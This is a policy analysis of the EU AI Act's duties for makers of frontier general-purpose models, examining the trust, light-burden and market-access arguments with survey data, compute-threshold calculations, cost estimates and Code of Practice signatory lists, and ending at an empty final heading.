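This list does not include distrust of the model, though other answers could reflect it. A manager who fears a privacy breach may well distrust the supplier, and one who lacks expertise may doubt that anyone in the company could catch the model's mistakes. But the most common reason is a shortage of skills, which no duty on OpenAI or Google would relieve. The Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI, 2026) looked at companies that had considered AI and decided against it, and concluded that they need training, internal rules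 and accessible legal guidance.

The answers are also an unreliable guide to what stops companies. Among medium-sized companies, 15.44 per cent in Denmark and 13.99 per cent in Finland named a lack of expertise as an obstacle, well above the EU average, although both countries usually lead in AI use. Companies may discover what they lack only once they try to use AI. Cette and colleagues raise the same difficulty in their study of 24 industries in 15 EU countries, which uses Eurostat's surveys from 2021 to 2025.

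Even so, their results are awkward for the trust argument. They group legal uncertainty, ethics, privacy and security as one set of concerns, and data, skills, compatibility and usefulness as another. Over the period, legal and ethical concerns became less important in predicting low adoption, while practical mismatches became more important. If distrust once seriously slowed AI adoption in Europe, it seems to have been easing before the duties on models could have had much effect.

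The clearest sign of distrust comes from a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps", published in October 2026. Almost half did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026). But the AI Act covers hiring and staff management in its high-risk rules, not its frontier-model rules. A company that won't let software decide promotions has no obvious reason to change its mind because the model's developer has tested it for cyberattacks. The main barriers in the survey were high investment costs, legal uncertainty and a lack of expertise.

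### What companies told the Bertelsmann researchers

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned a more detailed study, *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which drew on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose participants to cover different kinds of organisation, including SAP, BMW, start-ups and civil society groups. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave them access to its networks. This sample can show what kinds of problem exist, but not how common they are.

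Most of the participants supported the Act's aims. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, praised the Act for bringing "legal certainty and consumer trust", much as the safety advocates do. The complaints were mainly about carrying it out:

- The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 per cent with the risk-management rules that German banks already follow.
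- Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, did not know how it would keep "20 or 50 required documents" up to date.
- Several companies could not tell whether their products were high-risk, or which authority to ask.

Nearly all of these burdens come from the high-risk rules. The model rules caused trouble mainly because a downstream firm that retrains a general-purpose model beyond a certain amount of computation can become responsible for the modified model. BMW pointed out that only the original maker can fulfil some of the duties, such as having a copyright policy or providing information about cybersecurity. Rules for model makers can therefore leave their customers unsure which duties they have taken on.

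Some participants described how legal uncertainty puts customers off. Carsten Kraus gave the example of a small manufacturer that wants a camera to watch a worker's face and stop the machine in case of danger. The firm would first ask whether EU law allows this, and might drop the idea if it got no clear answer. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology firm, said that many users hesitated for fear of breaking the rules later, but that her company could usually reassure them and still closed its deals.

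A defender of the model duties can reply that Kraus's manufacturer is worried about a different part of the law. The manufacturer can't breach Article 55 by using somebody else's model. But that reply also limits the trust argument, because a duty on suppliers won't remove doubts that come from rules on customers' own conduct. Customers who know only that "the AI Act" exists may not distinguish between the rules for suppliers and the rules for themselves.

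The civil society groups in the study counted the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI, among the shortcomings of the European rules. Their complaint bears on Nemitz and Oueslati's insurance claim because the proposal dealt more directly than the Code does with who pays for such harm.

### What the duties change in a model

Nemitz and Oueslati cite two precedents to defend the claim that rules improve products. Google first said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to erasure, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Car makers have repeatedly called new emission limits unworkable, then met them soon afterwards. These cases are good evidence that companies can do what they have called impossible, but weaker evidence about trust, since nobody has shown that people searched more or bought more cars because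 of the rules.

There is hardly any record for frontier models, because the Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2026. A company that must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents will probably release fewer dangerous models than one that does none of this. But many of the largest developers ran such tests before the law required them, so the law itself could bring a smaller improvement than a list of the duties suggests.

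These tests also don't match what an ordinary buyer wants. An accountant wants a model that doesn't invent numbers, but a model can refuse every request for help with a weapon and still make up a figure in a quarterly report. The cybersecurity duty protects the model and its infrastructure against theft, not the customer's files. Incident reporting comes closest to meeting the accountant's needs, because a correction made after a serious failure could benefit every firm that uses the model.

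The systemic-risk label helps buyers in one indirect way. A small legal-technology firm told Hacker and colleagues that it had no real insight into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance in high-risk areas extremely difficult. The Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, so a firm that builds on one of the most capable open models has a right to information that it might not get for a smaller one. This is perhaps the best practical case for the trust argument, although the benefit comes from the general duties in Article 53, not the safety tests.

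Safety advocates could answer that everyday reliability is beside the point, because a disaster involving one model might frighten customers away from AI in general. A rule that prevents the disaster would then protect adoption even if no buyer thinks about the rule. This is plausible, but it is the older argument about severe harm with lost growth added to the damage. An official who thinks such a disaster very unlikely will not find the argument more persuasive in economic terms.

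Customers can also trust a model because it is dependable at work, even though it could contribute to a catastrophe by helping an attacker or, in a rare situation, acting against its operators' instructions. If the rules made customers more confident without reducing those dangers, more companies would depend on the models and an eventual failure would do more damage. For someone worried about loss of control, rising adoption is therefore a poor measure of whether the rules are working.

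### Whether buyers notice

European public opinion broadly supports regulation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, ran a survey in several countries in April 2025 and reported that citizens did not want AI rules weakened. AllMind AI's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* summarises a survey in 25 countries in which a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Portuguese survey that found transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust in AI in public administration.

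German respondents were less confident. The pollster Forsa interviewed 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, whose members sell testing and certification. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reported that 68 per cent had little or no confidence in official efforts to control AI risks. The low awareness of the Act is also a problem for the trust argument, since people can hardly trust a product more because of a law they don't know exists. People who buy software for companies probably know more about the law than the average citizen, though.

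People who support a rule in a survey also won't necessarily buy something because of it. They may want strict AI laws precisely because they don't intend to trust AI companies. The surveys are useful to advocates who want to show that lighter rules would be unpopular, but they are weak evidence of what a purchasing department will do.

Research on labels addresses that question more directly. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of an effect. But companies that comply with Article 55 don't get a label, and they send their safety reports to the AI Office, where customers don't see them. Uuk's request that the Commission publish summaries of its evaluations therefore matters for the trust argument as well as for enforcement.

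*Trust AI regulation?* (2025) models users, developers and regulators with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In the model, effective regulation, trustworthy AI and user trust emerge when users base their trust on how effective regulators are, provided that regulation doesn't cost too much. This supports the advocates' reasoning, but only if users can tell an effective regulator from a weak one. That is a demanding condition, and the AI Office has had little time to show which it is.

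In the Bertelsmann study, Hacker and colleagues report that clients increasingly prefer large, established providers because they assume these comply better. Jungheinrich, for instance, thought Adobe and Microsoft took their obligations seriously but saw "major deficits" among smaller vendors. If buyers trust well-known providers whatever the law requires, the duties add little trust, and regulation benefits the companies that were already ahead.

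The advocates can fairly reply that a legal minimum can improve a market even if buyers never study it. People who buy a toaster rarely read the electrical safety standard, but they can pick an unfamiliar brand because they assume that shops don't sell unsafe toasters. A minimum standard for models could likewise let a company choose a less famous supplier, but only if the company believes that the authorities enforce it. In late 2025 Zerhusen told the researchers that companies which took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage, because others ignored it while there was nobody to enforce it.

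Some evidence suggests that business customers have begun to pay attention to the law. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, which makes software for hospitals, had seen tenders requiring products to meet all present and future legal requirements that might apply. Compliance officers at client companies were also starting to ask questions. But a tender requirement that vague would not help a hospital tell a safer model from a more dangerous one.

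### Studies of regulation and adoption

AI use in Europe grew quickly before the model duties could be enforced. The share of companies using AI rose only from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 8.1 per cent in 2023, but then reached 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported by The Sofia Globe. In Finland, 55 per cent of companies used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Better and cheaper models are a much more likely cause of this growth than rules that could not yet be enforced.

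The share of European companies using AI rose by 6.5 percentage points in the year after the Act became law, so companies evidently didn't need the AI Office's supervision to start using AI. Supervision could still be useful, since adoption might have risen faster with it, or might later stall among cautious companies without it. The growth also counts against critics' claim that the Act stops European companies from using AI.

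A better test would compare similar companies with and without the rule. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, with an American experiment on more than a thousand managers. The researchers gave randomly chosen managers information about one of four kinds of regulation: a proposed general law on algorithms, rules from the agency for their industry, existing law such as liability and civil rights, or a data-privacy law. They then asked the managers how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, and the average answer was about 3.4.

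All four kinds of information lowered the number, especially in small firms. They also made managers see AI safety as more important. In a hypothetical budget, managers moved money towards planning an AI strategy and away from training staff and buying AI packages from vendors, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary of the experiment. Since most European companies would adopt AI by buying it, this result goes directly against the trust argument.

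The experiment doesn't quite test the advocates' claim. It measured intentions rather than purchases and took place before ChatGPT. More importantly, it reminded managers of laws that could get their own companies into trouble. None of the four texts mentioned that the maker of a model would have to test it before managers bought it. The researchers distinguish firms that use AI from firms that produce it, and suggest that rules slowing the users could still push the producers to innovate. A cheap way to test the trust argument on managers would be to repeat the experiment with a fifth group who read a short description of Article 55.

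The European evidence agrees with the American experiment and has similar limits. Cette and colleagues found less AI adoption in industries that depend strongly on digital technology when digital markets were heavily regulated. They had considered the opposite result possible, because clear rules on privacy or data can also encourage companies to invest. But they measured regulation before 2021, when the AI Act did not exist, and the rules they studied cover matters such as data access and online platforms. A law that requires a handful of model makers to test their products could have a different effect on their customers, and neither study measured that effect.

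## The argument that the duties are light and fall on a few firms

In response to the competitiveness agenda, safety advocates also argue that the systemic-risk duties can hardly hold back the European economy, because they apply to a handful of very rich companies that already do most of what the law requires. Some defenders of the rules add that lighter duties on model makers would leave the work to the smaller firms that build on their models. Much of the dispute over these claims took place in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began to apply.

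### The chief executives' letter and the reply

On 3 July 2025 leaders of large European companies sent the Commission an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. The letter appears on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a campaign for faster AI adoption led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 signatories, and the initiative's own copy later listed 58. They include top executives of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, but also of the supermarket chain Carrefour and the puzzle maker Ravensburger.

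The signatories wrote that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules endangered both European AI champions and the ability of all industries to use AI at scale. They wanted the pause to cover the high-risk rules and the model rules, so that companies could prepare and the Commission could simplify the rules. They did not estimate costs or call any particular duty on model makers excessive. Their one specific complaint about the model rules was that they would start in August even though the Code of Practice had not yet come out. The Commission did not offer a general grace period at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

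Caroli and Uuk (2025) answered the letter a week later in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. Laura Caroli had worked on AI as an adviser in the European Parliament, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken part in drafting the Code. The Commission released the Code a few hours after their article appeared, so the signatories' specific complaint no longer applied.

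Model makers could still object that they had only three weeks to study the Code's final text. Caroli and Uuk answered that the duties come from Articles 53 and 55, not from the Code, and that companies had known the starting date since 2024. They also expected a gentle first year, with dialogue before any investigation and no fines until August 2026. Makers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), they won't have to retrain a model if that is technically or economically infeasible and they justify this in their documentation.

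Most of the signatories had little reason to worry about Article 55. Carrefour and Lufthansa use AI but do not train frontier models, so their direct interest was in pausing the high-risk rules. Mistral, whose chief executive signed, had the clearest stake in the model rules. By mid-August it had also signed the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### How many firms the duties cover

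Caroli and Uuk write that "only a handful of companies" face the strictest duties. In a summary of the Code last updated in August 2025, the Future of Life Institute puts the number of companies with systemic-risk models at 5 to 15 worldwide, and in another passage it gives an estimate of 11. The European Commission refers only to a "small number of providers" on its *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page.

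The number was small because few companies could afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. A common approximation for the compute used in training is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

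| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Position under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Probably not a general-purpose model |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Just above the systemic-risk threshold |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times the threshold |

A university group or start-up that trains the smallest of these models will probably have no duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had suggested a lower threshold of 10^22, according to a comparison of the two texts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The 7-billion-parameter model would have exceeded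 that threshold. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models by non-commercial groups, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover.

The same small model would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold, more than a hundred times the amount in the example. The largest model is about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024.

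Companies near the threshold can't rely on the formula alone. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, describes the formula as one of two approaches, the other of which starts from the hardware used. Both become harder to apply when a model's architecture is complex. Companies must also count the computation they used to generate artificial training data, even if they later discarded the data. The guidelines call for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company that estimates 9 × 10^24 might already be over the threshold.

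The bigger difficulty for the advocates is that the number of companies above the fixed threshold has grown fast. In December 2023 The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted two companies with models above 10^25: OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, Inflection. By August 2025 the Future of Life Institute estimated that there were 11. The tens of models that Bertuzzi expected in April 2026 would raise the number further, though one company can have several. The Commission has also sent information requests to more than 30 companies, but a request does not show that a company has a systemic-risk model. The figure of "5 to 15" dates from the summer of 2025, so it is more than a year old in late 2026.

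The law gives the advocates a partial reply. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level will rise over time. A company whose model is slightly above the 10^25 threshold but well behind the frontier can therefore submit benchmark results and ask the Commission to lift the classification. But its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't escape the classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. Raising the threshold would spare all such companies this procedure, so advocates who stress how few firms the law covers have a reason to support the change.

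A model does not become safer, though, when other companies build better ones. If a 2025 model could help someone make a biological weapon, a similar model from a smaller company could do so in 2027. An advocate worried mainly about severe harm might reasonably want duties for both companies, but could then no longer promise that the duties would always fall on only a few firms.

### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

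Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. If a minor change were enough, the duties would reach far more than a few firms. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes a provider only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

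For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to reach that limit. A law firm that trained it on a billion tokens of contracts would remain a downstream firm, because it would use about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the limit.

When the company doing the retraining does not know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The guidelines use these figures only in that case, although artificialintelligenceact.eu presents them as the general rule. In the example, the substitute limit is about a quarter of the real one, so a model maker that keeps its compute secret can leave its customers with a stricter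 test.

A company that crosses the limit by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for what it changed. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. This partly answers BMW's complaint to the Bertelsmann researchers that only the original maker could fulfil some of the duties. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and comply with all of Article 55.

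The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the compute limit, but expects the number to rise. Its guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Almost a year after the guidelines came out, Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, called guidance on modifications "urgently needed" and suggested looking at how far the model's behaviour changes. Behaviour matters for safety because a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The compute test spares small firms, but it can miss a change that takes little compute and makes a model more dangerous.

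### What compliance costs

The Future Society, one of the advocates, produced the most detailed estimate. In its December 2023 analysis, it calculated what the European Parliament's draft Article 28b would cost the maker of a general-purpose model, as a share of the investment needed to build the model. The final column below adds up its separate estimates.

| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance as share of investment | Compliance in euros |
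|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | 1.34% | about €0.8 million |
| 10^25 | €234 million | 0.42% | about €1.0 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | 0.22% | about €1.0 million |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | 0.07% | about €1.4 million |

For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the organisation assumed that five additional employees on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal tests, at a cost of about €362,500. It added about €101,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. It based the last figure on the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk systems, which put a quality management system at about €330,000. That sum is a tiny part of a frontier model's budget but could be a serious expense for a small firm with a high-risk hiring tool.

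The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible, and recommended stricter duties than those then under negotiation, starting at 10^24. It chose Article 28b because this was the most demanding text on the table, and called its result an upper bound. It also described its figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations with significant limitations, and there are several reasons to think that they leave out important costs:

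- The investment figure includes the full price of the chips, which a company can use again for later models. A comparison with the cost of a single training run would make compliance look more expensive.
- The estimate counts only work that companies were not already doing. A newcomer without a testing team would have to pay for that too.
- It leaves out what a company loses if it has to delay a model, restrict it or make it safer after a bad test result.

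The most important of the three omissions is the cost of fixing models that fail evaluation and delaying their release. The Future Society assumed that a model trained with 10^26 operations would have a 90 per cent chance of failing its first external evaluation. It included the cost of a second evaluation, which it assumed the model would always pass. But if nine out of ten frontier models failed the first time, their makers would probably spend far more on fixing them than on evaluators' fees, and could lose months of sales. Meyers (2025) argues similarly in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that the real burden of the Act as a whole is likely to be its "substantive demands", not its reporting requirements.

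Even if testing and paperwork cost ten times as much as The Future Society estimated, they would still come to only about 4 per cent of the investment at the threshold, so the basic claim would hold. But the estimate can't show that the duties are light for a company whose model turns out to be dangerous. It also predates the Code, so it leaves out the cost of the Code's requirements, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

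### Mistral and smaller developers

The few firms covered could include European ones. A 100-billion-parameter model passes the threshold when trained on 17 trillion tokens, and Mistral is the European company that most obviously aims to compete at that level. By The Future Society's own figures, a developer training a model at 10^25 FLOP spends six times as large a share of its investment on compliance as one at 10^26. The duties are therefore a heavier burden for a company catching up with the frontier than for OpenAI or Google, even if the share is small for both. That matters for growth because, as Meyers argues, competition seems to be the main driver of technology use, and barriers to entry could slow it.

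ACT | The App Association, a trade group, made a more concrete version of the complaint in its spring 2025 comments on the third draft of the Code. The draft called for model evaluations comparable in quality to work in leading scientific journals or at major machine-learning conferences. A small company without the money or expertise could do less, but only after notifying the AI Office and agreeing on an alternative. The group objected that the draft did not define an acceptable alternative, and so in effect held small firms to the same standards as the largest developers.

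This complaint would be stronger if many small firms trained systemic-risk models. By The Future Society's figures, a company has to invest about €234 million in a single model to reach the threshold, and one that can raise that much can probably hire five testers. Advocates can also point out that the AI Office plans to support newcomers with systemic-risk models, and that Mistral found the Code workable enough to sign. But Mistral's signature is only modest evidence that the burden is light, because the duties would have applied to the company anyway and companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the regulator.

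### Whether lighter duties would burden downstream firms

The claim that weaker duties would move costs to downstream firms comes from the earlier fight over whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI at all. Caroli and Uuk do not make it, but small technology companies did, in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. The statement is undated, but it mentions a letter that three members of the European Parliament sent "in July" to Roberta Metsola, who became the Parliament's president in January 2022, so it can't be older than July 2022. It opposes attempts to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, which fits the debate of late 2022, about two years before Draghi's report.

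The alliance reasoned, much as the Future of Life Institute had in May 2022, that a law with duties only for the finished product would make small companies vouch for models they had not made. These companies could not examine the training data, document how the model was built or check how its maker had managed risks. The alliance feared that complying would be expensive for small firms, or even impossible. It therefore wanted the few model makers to carry "a fair share of the burden" before they sold access.

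This makes good economic sense because a model maker can test for a weakness once, while its customers might each have to look for it separately. If 500 firms each spent €2,000 checking for the same flaw, the total would be €1 million, about what The Future Society expected a maker at the threshold to pay for all its compliance. Teichmann adds a legal argument, proposing that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. On the first two, the company that trains a model clearly has responsibilities its customers can't take over, because it chooses the data and the safeguards and can foresee that someone might use the model to write malicious software.

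This argument supports Article 53 much better than Article 55. The problems the alliance listed concern information about the model, which Article 53 requires model makers to give downstream firms. If lawmakers removed the duty to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, that duty would not pass to a company selling hiring software, and the public would bear the risk. Some Article 55 work, such as fixing a flaw after a serious incident, does help downstream firms, but advocates overstate the case if they defend all the systemic-risk duties as relief for small business.

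The alliance's argument is also a weak response to the chief executives' letter, which asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both small firms and their suppliers. The alliance was objecting to a law that would put duties on small firms while exempting their suppliers. Under the pause, small firms would not have had to take over their suppliers' legal duties during those two years.

Strict rules for model makers could themselves move costs downstream in one situation. Under the guidelines, a maker can clearly exclude its model from the EU market. If another company still builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. If the maker excluded the model to avoid the duties of a provider, a small firm could end up with those duties and have little hope of fulfilling them.

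### What companies already do

Second, Caroli and Uuk claim that the duties mostly match existing practice. They point out that many of the companies already follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers agreed to at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, which acknowledged in Paris that the Code largely matched industry best practice.

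The Forum made this statement five months before the final Code, when only drafts existed. Caroli and Uuk say the text had become substantially weaker by July, so on safety it may have been even easier for companies to accept. But the Forum's members are among the developers with the most safety staff, and "many" companies following the Seoul commitments does not mean all do. Caroli and Uuk also admit that the published frameworks could improve on transparency and copyright. Those duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, so the claim that companies already comply is weakest for the rules that cover the most companies.

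The Code and the companies' own frameworks have the same core, a plan written in advance for finding severe risks and responding to them. On the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Safety and Security chapter also requires a company to:

- send the AI Office a report on each model before release and update it as risks change;
- build safety margins into the levels of risk it considers acceptable;
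- report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on their severity;
- protect whistleblowers and make particular people responsible for managing risk;
- keep records of its safety work for at least ten years.

Siméon Campos (2025), the founder of SaferAI, said in *The EU Code of Practice* that the Code had largely improved on a framework in which his organisation had tried to combine AI developers' practices with established risk management. If he is right, companies were not already doing everything set out in the Code.

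### What a light duty adds

If the companies already complied, critics could fairly ask why the EU needs the duties. One answer is that Article 55 would still bind a company that rewrote its own framework because a competitor had got ahead. The duties also apply to companies that never made voluntary promises or didn't keep them. In August 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that most developers of the most advanced models had signed the Code, with the notable exceptions of Meta and companies based in China. Companies that didn't sign still have to comply with the law if they offer such models in the EU. Caroli and Uuk add that a delay would have penalised the companies that prepared early, since their competitors could have avoided the expense.

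A binding duty also gives the AI Office information. Writing up test results that a company already has costs little, but it lets somebody outside the company see them and ask questions. This is the best answer to the suspicion that a cheap rule must be useless. A duty to test can still be expensive when a model fails, because the company then has to fix the problem or hold the model back. A company with a dangerous model should pay more than one with a safe model, but this means the advocates can't assure officials that the duties will always be cheap.

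The rules might still be too weak to make much difference. Caroli and Uuk themselves complained that the Code had been diluted, while arguing to industry that it required little of companies. Both claims can be true, but they give a critic some reason to doubt how much safety the final version provides. Article 55 requires companies to "mitigate" systemic risks, not eliminate them. Meyers notes this with approval, because eliminating them might be impossible. The less precisely the AI Office defines sufficient mitigation, the more companies can decide for themselves.

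The two sides also disagree about who shaped the Code. Meyers thinks civil society had too large a part in a document that industry and national regulators were supposed to draft, and warns that the result may not be the most efficient way to reach the law's goals. Caroli and Uuk complain that model makers had special workshops with the drafters and civil society did not. The Future of Life Institute's own summary supports a milder version of both complaints. Model makers had workshops in every drafting round, while civil society organisations had one workshop of their own. The founder of KIRA, one of the German safety advocates, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the risk-reduction measures.

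Even a well-written reporting duty does little if nobody checks the reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, academics, civil society organisations and some of the Code's drafters estimated in 2025 that the AI Office's two units for compliance and AI safety needed almost three times their staff. Hiring more staff would cost the EU money but add no duties for companies, and it would make it harder for them to treat the model report as a formality.

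## The argument from legal certainty and access to the EU market

The duties, however light, do little for safety if foreign developers ignore them. Most companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese, so defenders of the rules need a reason to expect these companies to comply. They usually cite access to the EU market, but they use the phrase for two different arguments.

The leverage argument explains why unwilling companies would comply:

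1. The duties bind any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.
2. The EU is too large a market to give up.
3. The Commission can penalise companies that stay and break the rules.
4. Foreign developers will therefore comply.

Nemitz and Oueslati rely on this reasoning when they write that companies that want access to the European market will have to comply. The third premise became credible only on 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

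According to the predictability argument, companies themselves benefit from the rules because they can plan for one settled rulebook and one supervisor, rather than many national laws or a law that politicians keep reopening. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that works with the AI Office, contrasts the single European law with more than 35 AI-related acts in the American states. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made the same case as enforcement began, saying that the Act gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

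### Signing the Code or declining

The Code of Practice combines a threat with a promise of predictability. The Code is voluntary, but *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024) calls it one of the Act's most important enforcement mechanisms. Farrell works for Pour Demain and Emborg for the Future of Life Institute.

To sign, a senior executive sends a form to the AI Office. There is no deadline, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* asked existing providers to sign before August 2025. A company can leave out a chapter, but then loses the benefits of the Code for the duties in that chapter. It can also withdraw at any time. The choice has these consequences:

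| | The company signs | The company declines |
|---|---|---|
| What it must show | That it follows the Code | That its own methods meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code |
| What the Commission concentrates on | Adherence to the Code | The measures that the company reports and explains |
| Requests for information and access to models | No increase announced | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
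| Gaps in the first year | The AI Office assumes good faith | No comparable promise |
| After 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaking the law | Fines for breaking the law |

In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised companies "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". It also offered to work closely with signatories during the first year so that they could keep putting models on the market without delay. Signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure they apply the Code consistently.

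A company that rejects the Code can't ignore it, because the Commission expects a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with the Code's. For example, a developer that uses its own method to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons has to explain how that method differs from the Code's and why it still satisfies Article 55. Nemitz and Oueslati expect this to take extensive effort, so a developer that declines to sign could do much of the Code's paperwork without the lighter supervision that signatories get.

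Critics on both sides doubt that signing brings legal certainty. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews quotes Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, who thought the Code went beyond the Act and burdened signatories more than other companies. A group of members of the European Parliament complained that the final text narrowed the Act and so created legal uncertainty. If the members are right, a company could follow every measure in the Code and still break the law. The Commission and the national governments' representatives on the AI Board have endorsed the Code as adequate, so a signatory that follows it seems unlikely to be fined, but the Court of Justice could still read the Act differently.

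### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews. A copy of the European Commission's list from April 2026 has 28 full signatories. By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had only 21. Eight little-known names, such as Accexible and Lawise, had disappeared from the page without explanation, and AI Studio Delta was new.

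| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

The length of this list is a poor guide to severe risk, because a company can sign without ever training a systemic-risk model. The few frontier developers matter most, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted the Safety and Security chapter. xAI will have to prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, but safety advocates care less about those. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

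On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, explained the company's refusal to sign the Code by writing that it introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta had already announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Its decision therefore can't have depended on the final wording, though it could have been based on the drafts.

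Meta has kept releasing models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company introduced Muse Spark Open, whose weights are public, soon after Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it wants to keep proprietary. If Meta offers either model in the EU and the model carries systemic risk, Article 55 applies even though Meta refused to sign, and open weights don't exempt it. Meta is therefore a better test of the leverage argument than any signatory.

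Most of the other big American developers signed the Code despite their complaints. Kent Walker of Google committed his company to it while warning that it could slow AI in Europe. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) infers that many companies preferred signing to the risk of non-compliance or a damaged reputation. This is some evidence of the EU's leverage, but signing adds little to a company's obligations, because the duties apply anyway and the company can withdraw.

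Signing has not spared companies questions either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about safety incidents in November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

### Signatures as a means of pressure

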